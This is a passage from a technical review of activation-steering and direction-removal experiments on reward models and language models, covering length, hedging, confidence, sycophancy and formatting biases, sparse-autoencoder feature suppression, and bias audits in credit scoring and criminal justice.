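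Directions extracted from meaningless contrasts are a stricter control than random directions. Kim and colleagues point out that even a randomly chosen set of images will produce a concept direction, so they repeat the extraction, typically 500 times, with different random examples as the contrast, and keep a concept only if the results are consistent. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, shuffle the labels and rerun the whole procedure. Directions from shuffled labels come from the same texts as the real direction, so they have more in common with it than random directions do.

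Steering toward contrasting concepts tests whether an effect is specific to one of them. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* steers language models toward topics such as Paris and compares the probabilities of words about Paris and words about Tokyo. The Paris direction has to favour words about Paris, the Tokyo direction has to favour words about Tokyo, and random directions should do neither. An auditor of reward models could compare a hedging direction with one for stated confidence. If both lower the reward by the same amount on the same answers, the cause is probably the disturbance to the model's activations rather than hedging. Reversing the sign of the steering dose also tests specificity, but only at a middle layer. At the final layer, a negative dose reverses the effect by arithmetic, whatever the direction represents.

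The most important check is to test the direction on pairs that were not used to create it. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction that predicts when a small language model will abandon a correct answer after the user objects. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of giving in scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen case of holding firm, so 0.5 is chance. In a pilot with 52 conversations, the direction scored 0.81 on the conversations used to create it and 0.53 on new questions. Each activation had 1,536 numbers, enough for a difference of means to separate almost any labelling of 52 examples. With 355 conversations, the best result on new questions was only 0.58. The method itself worked, since it scored 1.00 at detecting whether the user had objected.

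They held out whole questions because conversations about the same question are near-duplicates. But testing on new questions doesn't always show whether a direction depends on particular wording. Zolfaghari's directions separated the two kinds of model almost perfectly, and in most cases still did so on a different set of questions. On reworded versions of the original kind of question, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. A hedging direction based on one fixed opening could also fail on hedges with different wording.

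A direction may also work in one format but not another. Yang and colleagues used held-out multiple-choice questions to choose the steering layer for each of three language models, then steered the models' answers to 20 open-ended prompts. Another model rated the sycophancy of each answer from 0 to 100. At a dose of +3 standard deviations, the average rating rose from 23.0 to 49.5 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu 3. For OLMo 3 it rose only from 27.2 to 28.0, although a dose of −3 lowered it to 16.2.

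## What steering experiments on reward models have found

Some experiments add or remove a concept direction at a reward model's final layer, where steering is simple arithmetic on the score. Others suppress individual features at earlier layers, and the remaining layers then process the change.

### Adding six concept directions

Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts from pairs of contrasting responses, then added each direction to the activations of Skywork and ArmoRM at doses from −2 to 2 and fitted a slope. The cosines below are between each concept direction and the reward head's weights, w.

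| Concept | Skywork cosine | Skywork slope | Slope ÷ cosine | ArmoRM cosine | ArmoRM slope | Slope ÷ cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | +1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | +0.0034 | 0.046 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | +0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 | 0.062 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | +0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | +0.0079 | 0.099 |
| Formality | 0.287 | +0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | +0.0040 | 0.085 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | +0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | +0.0063 | 0.102 |
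| Hedging | 0.245 | +0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | +0.0063 | 0.079 |

Skywork's reward rose almost perfectly linearly with steering strength. Nadaf reads this as strong evidence that the model represents these concepts as directions, but the library steers at the final layer by default, where almost any direction would produce a nearly linear change in reward. The nearly constant ratio of slope to cosine also follows from the final-layer identity, so the steering runs provide very little information beyond the cosines.

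The slopes for confidence and hedging are harder to explain. The two concepts are near-opposites, so a reward model that favours one should penalise the other. Yet both slopes are positive and almost equal. The likeliest explanation is that both directions contain something else that Skywork rewards, such as general quality. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part and an opposed part, and the opposed part has the same size but opposite sign in the two directions. Then:

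shared part = (0.766 + 0.711) / 2 = 0.74

opposed part = (0.766 − 0.711) / 2 = 0.03

On this assumption, about 96% of the confidence slope is unrelated to confidence. Another of Nadaf's measurements also supports a shared part. Directions from Skywork's responses to four kinds of preference pair (helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity) had pairwise cosines of 0.53 to 0.92, far above those of random directions.

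The agreement slope may have the same problem. It is the largest of the six, and Nadaf suggests agreement as a candidate for editing out of the reward head. If the agreement direction mostly reflects general quality, that edit would remove much of what the reward model gets right. An auditor could check this by removing what the six directions have in common and measuring the slopes again.

### ArmoRM's many objectives

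ArmoRM's slopes are roughly a hundredth of Skywork's, mostly because its scores are on a much smaller scale. One unit of a concept direction changes Skywork's score by 11 to 16% of its average gap between better and worse responses in the helpfulness pairs. For ArmoRM, the change is 4 to 10% of its own average gap, so it is still less sensitive to these directions.

The ratio of slope to cosine also varies more in ArmoRM, from 0.046 to 0.102, because ArmoRM has no single weight vector w. Its head scores 19 objectives separately. Another network reads the prompt and assigns the objectives weights that sum to one, and a fixed matrix then adjusts the result to reduce bias. Nadaf computes the cosines with the plain average of the 19 weight vectors, which may differ from the combination ArmoRM uses for a given prompt.

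Suppose a hedging direction has a slope of +0.02 on one objective and −0.01 on another. On a prompt that gives these objectives weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the overall slope is 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.01 = +0.017. On a prompt with the weights reversed, it is −0.007. The average vector gives +0.005 for both prompts, which hides the change of sign. A single slope for this kind of reward model therefore depends on the mix of prompts in the audit set.

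### Contributions to the score and effects on it

Nadaf found that a component's contribution to the score does not predict its effect, but tested only one pair of responses for each of three categories (helpfulness, correctness and safety). For each of the model's 64 attention and feed-forward components, Nadaf used the library to compare the component's contribution along w with the change in score from activation patching, which replaces the component's output for the preferred response with its output for the rejected one.

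The rank correlations between a step's contribution and the effect of patching it were −0.45, −0.26 and −0.07 in Skywork, and −0.28, +0.13 and +0.08 in ArmoRM. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward step made the largest contribution, 5.60 points, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first feed-forward step changed the score by 30.31 points.

Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy, arguing that other parts of the network can compensate for a late step but not for an early one. Redundancy can't explain the result for the last feed-forward step, because only the final normalisation and the head come after it. The patching procedure may explain the mismatch instead. The library copies activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter response, so if the rejected response is shorter, the preferred response's last token keeps its own activation.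 The head reads only that token, so in those cases patching the last feed-forward step changes nothing. At the first layer, the same procedure mixes the words of two responses, which may be why the score changed by nearly five times the average helpfulness gap.

This is limited evidence about how reward models work, since it comes from only three pairs per model, but it is a good reason not to choose a steering layer by the size of its contribution to the score. Reading the score from too early a layer is also unreliable. When Nadaf projected each layer's activations onto w, the gap between preferred and rejected responses in Skywork reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network.

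### Removing a direction

Fein and colleagues removed directions from five reward models. With v for a direction of length 1 and α for the strength of the removal, they replaced the final activation h with:

h′ = h − α(v·h)v

Setting α = 1 removes the whole component along the direction, which is null-space projection. Setting α = 0.5 leaves half of the component, and α = 1.5 leaves half with the opposite sign. To remove several directions, the researchers first made them perpendicular to one another and then subtracted the component along each in turn.

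At the final layer, removing a direction is the same as editing the reward head:

w·h′ + b = (w − α(w·v)v)·h + b

At α = 1, the new weights are perpendicular to v, so the average score difference between the texts used to define v is exactly zero. Because the algebra guarantees this result, testing whether the method works requires other texts.

### Length

The length direction pointed from concise to padded correct solutions of grade-school math problems. The "padding effect" below is the percentage-point change in accuracy when a wrong solution is compared with a padded correct solution instead of a concise one. The last two columns give results for the same projection on RewardBench 2, whose responses cover many other subjects.

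| Reward model | Padding effect before | Padding effect after | Reward-length correlation before | Reward-length correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, built on DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
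| AllenAI, built on Llama 3.1 8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The projection almost eliminated the padding effect in the DeBERTa model and cut it by about three quarters in three of the others. The Skywork model built on Llama improved by only 2 points. Accuracy on concise solutions changed by less than one point in the four newer models. After the projection, the DeBERTa model scored below 50% on both kinds of solution because it had been using only length.

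On RewardBench 2, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067 in the DeBERTa model but rose slightly in the other four, although the rise was significant only in the AllenAI model. A rise would be expected if the newer models penalise padding, because removing a penalty raises the scores of long responses. Fein and colleagues describe it as undoing an overcorrection. However, the correlations were already positive, and the projection moved them further from zero. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the longer responses deserve their higher scores, which the correlation doesn't measure.

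The projection reduced the reward models' general accuracy only slightly. On RewardBench 2, removing the length direction lowered accuracy by 2.2 points in the DeBERTa model, 1.9 in the AllenAI model and less than one in the others. Removing the directions for length, hedging, stated confidence and answer position together lowered it by at most 1.9 points. The statistical test was lenient, though, because it was designed only to rule out losses of 5 points or more.

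### Hedging

The hedging direction came from the same hedged and direct openings that Fein and colleagues used to test the reward models. Removing it almost eliminated the accuracy penalty for hedging a correct answer. After the removal, the effect of hedging on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

A good reward model favours direct answers over hedged ones mainly when it ranks the correct answer first. The table shows how often each model preferred the direct version of the correct answer to the hedged version, averaged over four question sets. The first two columns cover questions on which the reward model ranked the correct answer first, and the last two cover the rest.

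| Reward model | Ranked correctly, before | Ranked correctly, after | Ranked wrongly, before | Ranked wrongly, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, built on DeBERTa | 70% | 59% | 54% | 40% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 0.6B | 99% | 63% | 91% | 39% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 8B | 97% | 68% | 92% | 48% |
| AllenAI, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 72% | 74% | 33% |
| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 65% | 94% | 39% |

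Before the projection, three of the models preferred direct answers almost regardless of whether they could answer the question. Removing the direction widened the difference between questions the models could and could not answer in every model, from 4 to 26 points in the Skywork model built on Llama. So these models contained information about when hedging is appropriate, but a strong general preference for directness had hidden it. In the two-number example from the previous section, projection also removed the sensible treatment of hedging, but real reward models evidently encode some of that treatment along other directions. A drawback is that the newer models now prefer the hedged version of roughly a third of the answers they rank correctly.

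The direction also generalized to ordinary responses. The projection changed the preferred response in 257 comparisons on RewardBench 2. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, rated the newly preferred responses modestly higher for expressed uncertainty, at 3.29 out of 10 compared with 2.40 for the responses they replaced.

The hedging direction contains more than hedging, as Nadaf's positive slope for it also suggests. Removing it from one Skywork model shrank the average gap between chosen and rejected responses on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 to 5.2 points, while accuracy barely changed. Differences in hedging seem unlikely to have made up three quarters of the gap between good and bad responses on a general benchmark. Ranking accuracy doesn't reflect this change because it depends only on which response scores higher. If a developer trained a policy on the edited reward with the same KL penalty, the penalty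 would be much stronger relative to the reward.

### Finding the right strength

For stated confidence, Fein and colleagues removed, at varying strengths, the directions associated with the labels "low", "medium" and "high". They then repeated their test of how well the preferred label tracks whether the reward model can answer the question. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Reward model | No removal | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
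|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| OpenAssistant, built on DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Full removal doubled the correlation in the larger Qwen model but cut it by more than half in the two models built on Llama. Half-strength removal helped the AllenAI model and made almost no difference to the Skywork model built on Llama. At α = 1.5, the correlation fell close to zero in all four newer models, possibly because the reversed directions made each model prefer the same label for nearly every answer, which would make the label uninformative.

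The confidence directions therefore seem to combine an unjustified preference for high confidence with useful information about whether the answer is right. Removing part of them can reduce the preference without destroying the information, but the best amount to remove differs between reward models. A developer would need to choose the amount on one set of questions and confirm it on another, because the chosen amount will tend to score better on the questions used to choose it.

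### Why removal fails on sycophancy

The sycophancy direction came from comparing answers that agreed with a user's suggestion with answers that disagreed. Removing it reduced both helpful and harmful agreement. In the table, "harmful agreement" means the reward model ranks a user's wrong answer first on a question it otherwise gets right. "Helpful agreement" means it ranks a user's right answer first on a question it otherwise gets wrong. The figures are simple averages over the four question sets.

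| Reward model | Harmful agreement before | Harmful agreement after | Helpful agreement before | Helpful agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, built on DeBERTa | 67% | 64% | 44% | 29% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 0.6B | 46% | 35% | 47% | 26% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 8B | 26% | 18% | 44% | 26% |
| AllenAI, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 50% | 82% | 28% |
| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 24% | 39% | 27% |

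Helpful agreement fell more than harmful agreement in every model. The AllenAI model fared worst, with helpful agreement falling 54 points and harmful agreement falling 2. On the mathematics problems, its harmful agreement rose from 76% to 89%.

Fein and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a more complex bias than length or hedging, and they support this with a second test. They trained a linear classifier to separate two groups of activations, removed the direction it used, and trained another. For length and hedging, the first classifier reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. The second classifier usually scored close to chance, so a single direction held most of the information. For sycophancy, the first classifier reached only 0.49 to 0.77.

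The comparison is not quite fair because the sycophancy classifier had a harder task than the other two. The length classifier separated long answers from short ones, and the hedging classifier separated hedged answers from direct ones. The sycophancy classifier had to separate harmful agreement from helpful agreement, which requires knowing whether the user is right. The equivalent task for hedging would be to separate hedges on right answers from hedges on wrong ones. The results still count against this method of reducing sycophancy, because removing a single agreement direction treats all agreement alike, while the correction developers want depends on whether the user is right.

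### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which Movva and colleagues used to find features in preference data, offer a more selective way to edit activations. The autoencoder rebuilds each activation from the few features that are active:

z = encoder(h), h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + constant

Each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ and an activity zᵢ that varies with the text. Researchers usually name a feature by examining the passages that activate it most. To suppress a feature, they set its activity to zero before reconstructing the activation. Apart from any reconstruction error, this changes only the tokens where the feature was active, whereas projecting out a concept direction can change other tokens too.

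Despite this selectivity, sparse autoencoders do not always outperform simpler methods. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared techniques for controlling language models in the AxBench benchmark and found that plain prompting steered outputs better than any activation-based method. Fein and colleagues chose difference-of-means directions because these directions performed best at detecting concepts in the same benchmark.

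### Suppressing formatting features

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders in *SteerRM* to reduce formatting bias in six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold type, and then remove the markup without changing the words. They ranked features by how much more active each was on the Markdown version and how consistent the difference was, then suppressed the top ten while the reward model ran.

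Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3 of 32. One feature in layer 3 responded to the double asterisks that mark bold type. Another, in layer 1, responded to headings and code blocks but also to software instructions in general, so it was less clear whether it tracked formatting or content.

The test was RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong answers. The wrong answer has better formatting in the hard split, the right answer does in the easy split, and the two match in the normal split. The table gives average accuracy across the six reward models. "Direct subtraction" means subtracting the average activation difference between the Markdown and plain versions from every response's activations, without using a sparse autoencoder.

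| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| SteerRM | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Direct subtraction | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

SteerRM raised scores by 7.3 points on the hard split and lowered them by 5.1 on the easy one, where formatting had helped the models choose the right answer. This narrowed the gap between easy and hard from 42 points to about 30. A reward model that ignored formatting would score about the same on all three splits, so most of the style preference remained.

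Direct subtraction did much more damage. In two of the models, it reversed the preference. The Skywork model's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% on the easy split and rose from 47.3% to 81.5% on the hard one. Accuracy on the normal split also fell, so the models had become worse at judging content. Sun and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires sparse features, because the average difference mixes formatting with quality.

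That conclusion is too broad, because Fein and colleagues lost little accuracy when they projected out average differences at the final layer. The results may differ because of the amount removed. Projection removes only as much of a direction as each response contains, while direct subtraction removes the same amount from Markdown and plain text. Sun and colleagues also subtracted at every layer they steered. The residual stream carries each subtraction forward, so the total may have been several times the natural gap between the two versions. Subtracting less, and at only one layer, would be a fairer comparison.

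SteerRM's results depend on which features it selects. Choosing features from 100 pairs of answers instead of 500 reduced the Skywork model's gain on the hard split from 9.2 points to 1.4. Features identified in that model also had different effects when Sun and colleagues suppressed them in other models. In the Tulu reward model, suppressing them raised hard accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3% but lowered easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2% and normal accuracy from 73.8% to 63.4%. The reward models have similar formatting features because they share a base model, but those features affect their scores differently.

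SteerRM's sparse autoencoders came from the base model rather than the reward models, which introduces another source of error. Even with no feature suppressed, rebuilding the activations in the first ten layers changed the Skywork model's reward by an average of 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer. A comparison with rebuilt but otherwise unedited activations would show how much of SteerRM's effect comes from removing formatting.

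A smaller test extended the method to politeness. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 mathematics and coding comparisons lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. Suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%. The drop was only nine comparisons, and polite phrases are much easier to isolate than agreement with a mistaken user.

### A reward model made of readable features

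Developers can also build a sparse autoencoder into the reward model from the start. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, kept the first half of a Llama model's layers, encoded the last token's activation as sparse features, and trained a linear head on those features. In this design, called SARM, the score is:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_m z_m

Each weight is the change in reward per unit of one feature, so an auditor can read these effects from the weights without steering. A developer can change a preference by editing one weight. Multiplying wᵢ by a constant c changes a response's score by (c − 1)wᵢzᵢ, which is zero when the feature is inactive.

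The researchers tested this by rescaling the weight of the feature most strongly associated with safe answers. This raised the scores of the preferred answers to safety prompts and left the distribution of other scores largely unchanged. The formula guarantees that changing a feature's weight changes the scores of answers that activate it, so the result shows only that this feature is selective. The largest version of SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional Skywork model of the same generation, so the design did not reduce accuracy. Newer reward models have since scored much higher.

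The weights are only as informative as the feature labels. GPT-4o labelled one positively weighted feature "ethical considerations", but the passages that activate it include the stock closing phrase "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Rewarding that phrase would be a spurious preference, and an auditor who relied on the label would miss it.

### Interventions at a middle layer

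*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) intervened at layer 12 of four reward models. It started with pairs of responses that a reward model ranked correctly, then altered the responses until the ranking flipped. One kind of alteration used GPT-4o to paraphrase a response. Another added a warning such as "This response may be harmful or misleading" to the better answer and an endorsement such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the worse one. These added sentences resemble the confidence scores that Leng and colleagues attached to responses, but a reward model isn't obviously wrong to give a lower reward to an answer that calls itself harmful.

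The study compared three ways to restore the original ranking:

- **Direct steering** subtracts a multiple of the average activation difference between altered and original responses.
- **Feature steering** suppresses the 200 sparse features whose activity rose most after the alteration.
- **A learned correction** leaves the activations alone and adds a second score, which a small linear model calculates from all the sparse features.

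The table shows results for added warnings and endorsements on Anthropic's harmlessness data. The unmodified models scored 87.0% (Llama) and 83.0% (Qwen) on RewardBench 2.

| Reward model and method | Flipped pairs corrected | Original pairs still correct | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork on Llama 3.1 8B, direct steering | 10.3% | 86.5% | 85.1% |
| Skywork on Llama 3.1 8B, feature steering | 25.2% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
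| Skywork on Llama 3.1 8B, learned correction | 81.3% | 96.1% | 86.4% |
| Skywork on Qwen3 4B, direct steering | 40.8% | 47.6% | 16.9% |
| Skywork on Qwen3 4B, feature steering | 60.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |
| Skywork on Qwen3 4B, learned correction | 95.2% | 93.9% | 82.6% |

Feature steering corrected more pairs than direct steering, but it lowered the Qwen model's RewardBench 2 score by 25 points. Direct steering lowered that score by 66 points in this setting, but by almost nothing when the direction came from paraphrases. Both methods used a large steering strength, five times the average difference. The study also tested strengths of one, ten and fifteen times that difference. Methods based on sparse features generally struck a better balance between correcting flipped pairs and preserving the original rankings.

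The learned correction did best in this test, but learning it is closer to training a small second reward model than to steering. It was learned from altered pairs like those in the test, so it could have relied on their wording. When the researchers replaced the warnings and endorsements with new ones in a different style, it corrected 68.7% of the flipped pairs in the Llama model, down from 81.3%.

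## Where steering and text edits agree and clash

Nadaf tested Skywork and ArmoRM with both text edits and steering, and the two methods often gave opposite signs. Each text-edit test compared two answers that differed in one feature. The length pairs had the same content at normal length and three to four times that length. The confidence pairs compared an authoritative tone with a hedged one. The sycophancy pairs compared an answer that flattered the user and agreed with a false claim with one that honestly corrected it.

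The text results below are values of Cohen's d, the mean score difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A positive value means the model scored the longer, more confident or more flattering answer higher. The slopes are for the closest matching concept directions: verbosity, confidence and agreement.

| Feature | Skywork, text test | Skywork, steering slope | ArmoRM, text test | ArmoRM, steering slope |
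|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.13 | +0.911 | −0.02 | −0.0032 |
| Confidence | −2.08 | +0.766 | +2.40 | +0.0063 |
| Sycophancy | −5.82 | +1.002 | −11.92 | +0.0034 |

Steering and text edits have effects of opposite sign for all three attributes in Skywork, but only for sycophancy in ArmoRM. The sizes of the effects can't be compared, because d depends on how consistent the differences are across pairs. For example, penalties of 1.00 and 1.28 points on two pairs would give a d of about −5.8, and so would penalties of 0.100 and 0.128 points.

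The text tests are also small, with three pairs for length and two for each other feature. Skywork must have penalised flattery in both sycophancy pairs to reach −5.82, but a reward model with no preference would do so by chance a quarter of the time. Nadaf recommends at least 30 pairs per feature for any firm claim.

### Why the signs differ

Nadaf attributes the sycophancy clash to Skywork rewarding substantive agreement, meaning correctness, and penalising flattery. This is plausible, because Fein and colleagues found that later Skywork models usually still ranked the right answer first when the user suggested a wrong one. But the explanation does not cover length or confidence.

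A simpler explanation covers all three features. Nadaf's library steers at the final layer by default, where the slope has essentially the same sign as the average score difference between the paired texts that defined the direction. If Nadaf kept this default, Skywork must have scored the agreeable texts in those pairs higher on average. The sycophancy test used different texts and got the opposite result. In that case, both results come from comparing the scores of texts, and they clash because the texts differ.

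For example, suppose a reward model gives 2 points for correctness, subtracts 1 for flattery and ignores agreement. If the pairs that define the direction compare a response that agrees with a true claim to one that disputes it, the agreeing response scores 2 points higher and the slope is positive. If the text test compares a response that flatters the user and agrees with a false claim to one that corrects it, the agreeing response scores 3 points lower. The signs clash even though the model has no preference for or against agreement. Scoring the pairs that defined Skywork's direction as ordinary text would show whether something similar happened there.

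The confidence result supports this explanation. The text test compared confident answers with hedged ones, so it also tested hedging. Skywork scored the hedged answers higher, which matches its positive slope for hedging (+0.711) but contradicts its positive slope for confidence. Because both slopes are positive, any clear result would have contradicted one of them.

### A larger comparison on language models

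Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, compared the two methods on language models that make decisions about people. They looked for gender and racial bias in four tasks:

- **Criminal justice:** convict or acquit a defendant, or choose between life imprisonment and death, based on one utterance in African American Language or White Mainstream English. There were 500 pairs of utterances.
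- **Credit scoring:** rate 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks.
- **University admissions:** accept or reject applicants based on their grades, activities, recommendation letters and first name.
- **Medicine:** answer multiple-choice board-exam questions about patients.

To find a gender direction, they ran sentences with varying amounts of gendered language through each model. They gave each sentence a disparity score, which is the probability the model assigned to "female" concepts minus the probability it assigned to "male" ones. They then subtracted the average activation of neutral sentences from each sentence's activation and weighted the results by the disparity scores. They used separate validation sentences to choose the layer and the scale of the dose. They found race directions similarly, using texts in the two dialects.

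The steering step first removes whatever amount of the concept the input already contains:

steered activation = h − [(h − h₀)·v]v + λkv

Here h₀ is the average neutral activation, v is the steering direction, scaled to length 1, and λ is the dose. The scale k is the range of the validation sentences along v divided by the range of their disparity scores. If the sentences range from −6 to +6 along v and their scores range from −0.8 to +0.8, k is 12 / 1.6 = 7.5. Cyberey and colleagues applied 11 doses from −1 to 1 at every token and fitted a line to the model's decisions.

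For comparison, they edited the gender, dialect or name in the input. In the steered runs, they neutralized or removed explicit mentions of gender and race. Both methods showed little bias in admissions and medicine, where most models had group differences below 1 percentage point, so steering does not show a large bias everywhere.

### Credit scoring: a second text edit supports steering

In credit scoring, steering showed a larger gender effect than changing the gender word did. The table shows effects on the predicted rate of bad credit, in percentage points. Negative values favour women. The two steering figures use directions from different datasets.

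| Model | Steering | Changing the gender word | Using strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.11 and −4.82 | −0.69 | −4.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −2.36 and −0.93 | −1.16 | −2.94 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B, a finance model | −3.66 and −2.15 | +1.10 | −1.84 |

For Qwen2.5 7B, every estimate was between −0.9 and −1.8.

The name test is an independent check on steering. Cyberey and colleagues removed the gender word and added first names from US birth records. Names given more often to girls tended to lie further toward the feminine end of the steering direction, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.82. When the test included all but the most ambiguous names, the effect on credit ratings was only −0.2 to −0.6 points. With the most strongly gendered names, the effect was much closer to the steering estimates. In Fin-Llama3, the effect of names also had the same sign as the steering effect,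 while the effect of the gender word did not.

The agreement in sign is stronger evidence than the close match in size, because the sizes are not directly comparable. A steering estimate is the change per unit of λ, and moving from the masculine end to the feminine end takes two units, whereas a text estimate is the whole difference between two groups. Names can also suggest age or ethnicity, so the text estimate may reflect more than gender.

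### Criminal justice: the methods disagree

The conviction results are harder to reconcile. Positive values in this table mean more convictions for Black defendants, in percentage points.

| Model | Changing the dialect | Naming the defendant's race | Steering, dialect direction | Steering, racial identity direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | +3.21 | +2.69 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | +6.61 | +6.39 |
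| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | +2.25 | +1.75 |
| Saul 7B, a legal model | +2.91 | −14.70 | +19.66 | +4.62 |

Naming the defendant's race lowered convictions of Black defendants in every model, while steering raised them. Perhaps explicitly mentioning race triggers the models' training against discrimination, but changing the dialect or activations does not.

Cyberey and colleagues argue that steering is more robust because its two directions give effects with the same sign, but both could still be wrong. In the first three models, the cosine between the two directions ranges from 0.68 to 0.84, so they partly repeat the same measurement. In Saul, where the directions come from different layers, one gives an effect four times as large as the other. The dialect direction may also include informality. Unlike in credit scoring, no independent text edit supports the steering result.

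To test for side effects, the study also estimated how much of the variation in each model's decisions came from legitimate factors, such as credit history. In credit scoring, steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, compared with 0.02 for the gender word and 0.07 for names. Steering's advantage was smaller in admissions. In Ministral, the share due to grades was 0.63 at baseline, 0.58 to 0.59 with steering and 0.60 with names.

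### What carries over to graders

The method is easy to apply to a language model acting as a judge, because a judge also assigns probabilities to its verdicts. But a reward model assigns no probabilities to words, so the disparity scores would have to come from human labels or another model. Starting every response from the same neutral point would still work for hedging but makes less sense for length, because no length is neutral and an auditor can't remove length from a text.

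The ideal slope also differs. A fair credit model should have a gender slope of zero, but a good reward model should change its score when an answer hedges, in opposite directions for right and wrong answers.

An auditor could adapt the name test to graders by writing hedges of increasing strength, from "probably" to "I really don't know", and measuring where each lies along the hedging direction. If stronger hedges lie further along it and the reward changes as the steering slope predicts, the steering and text-edit results support each other.

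### Activations that no text produces

Steering can create activations that no text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions do this, including adding the average difference between two groups of activations. Many conclusions still hold if these unusual activations don't affect later layers, but they can be misleading if the activations trigger parts of the network that ordinary inputs leave inactive.

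Their worked example is a small network whose score is the sum of three units. The network has two inputs of type A and two of type B, and steering adds the average difference between the types to the B inputs.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
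| B, second, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The A inputs score 0.375 higher than the B inputs on average, and steering the B inputs raises their scores by exactly 0.375 on average. Yet two thirds of the steering effect comes from unit 3, which no natural input activates. Steering and text comparisons can therefore show the same average effect through different mechanisms.

Larger steering doses make the problem worse. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models this by assuming that a language model's ability to use an activation declines as the dose grows in either direction. Damage to a language model often shows up as garbled text, but a damaged reward model still outputs an ordinary-looking number.

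Nadaf's library checks how far an altered activation is from the average natural one, relative to the normal spread in each direction, and flags any distance above 2. But an ordinary activation of 4,096 numbers is typically about √4096 = 64 from the average on this measure, so the threshold would flag almost everything. Comparing steered activations with natural ones from other texts would be more informative.

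### Doses far above natural ones

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether steering still works at a natural size. They gave language models prompts with ten worked examples, such as English words with their Spanish translations, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then tried to restore the correct behaviour by steering. The table gives each effect as a share of the gain from copying the unshuffled prompt's activations into the steered layer and every later one.

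| | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation change (median length) | 2.74 | 0.78 |
| Length of the steering vector | 210.80 | 20.22 |
| Effect at full size | 54% | 82% |
| Effect at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Effect of copying the natural activation at the steered layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |

The steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural change, and they did almost nothing when scaled down to that length. Copying in the real activation at that layer also did almost nothing. The useful information may have been at other tokens or formed in later layers, in which case no natural-sized change there could have worked. In Qwen, three comparison directions of the same length as the steering vector had effects of 61 to 67%, larger than the steering vector's. Two came from the difference between correct and shuffled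 prompts for the same task, and the third was another task's steering vector. Llama responded much more selectively.

These are only two cases, which the researchers chose because steering worked well in them. Natural-sized changes can work elsewhere, as in another experiment where Shih and colleagues trained models to write out each step of a puzzle. Replacing the internal record of one step with that of a different step redirected the next step in 80% of cases on one puzzle and 91% on another, compared with about 2% for random changes.

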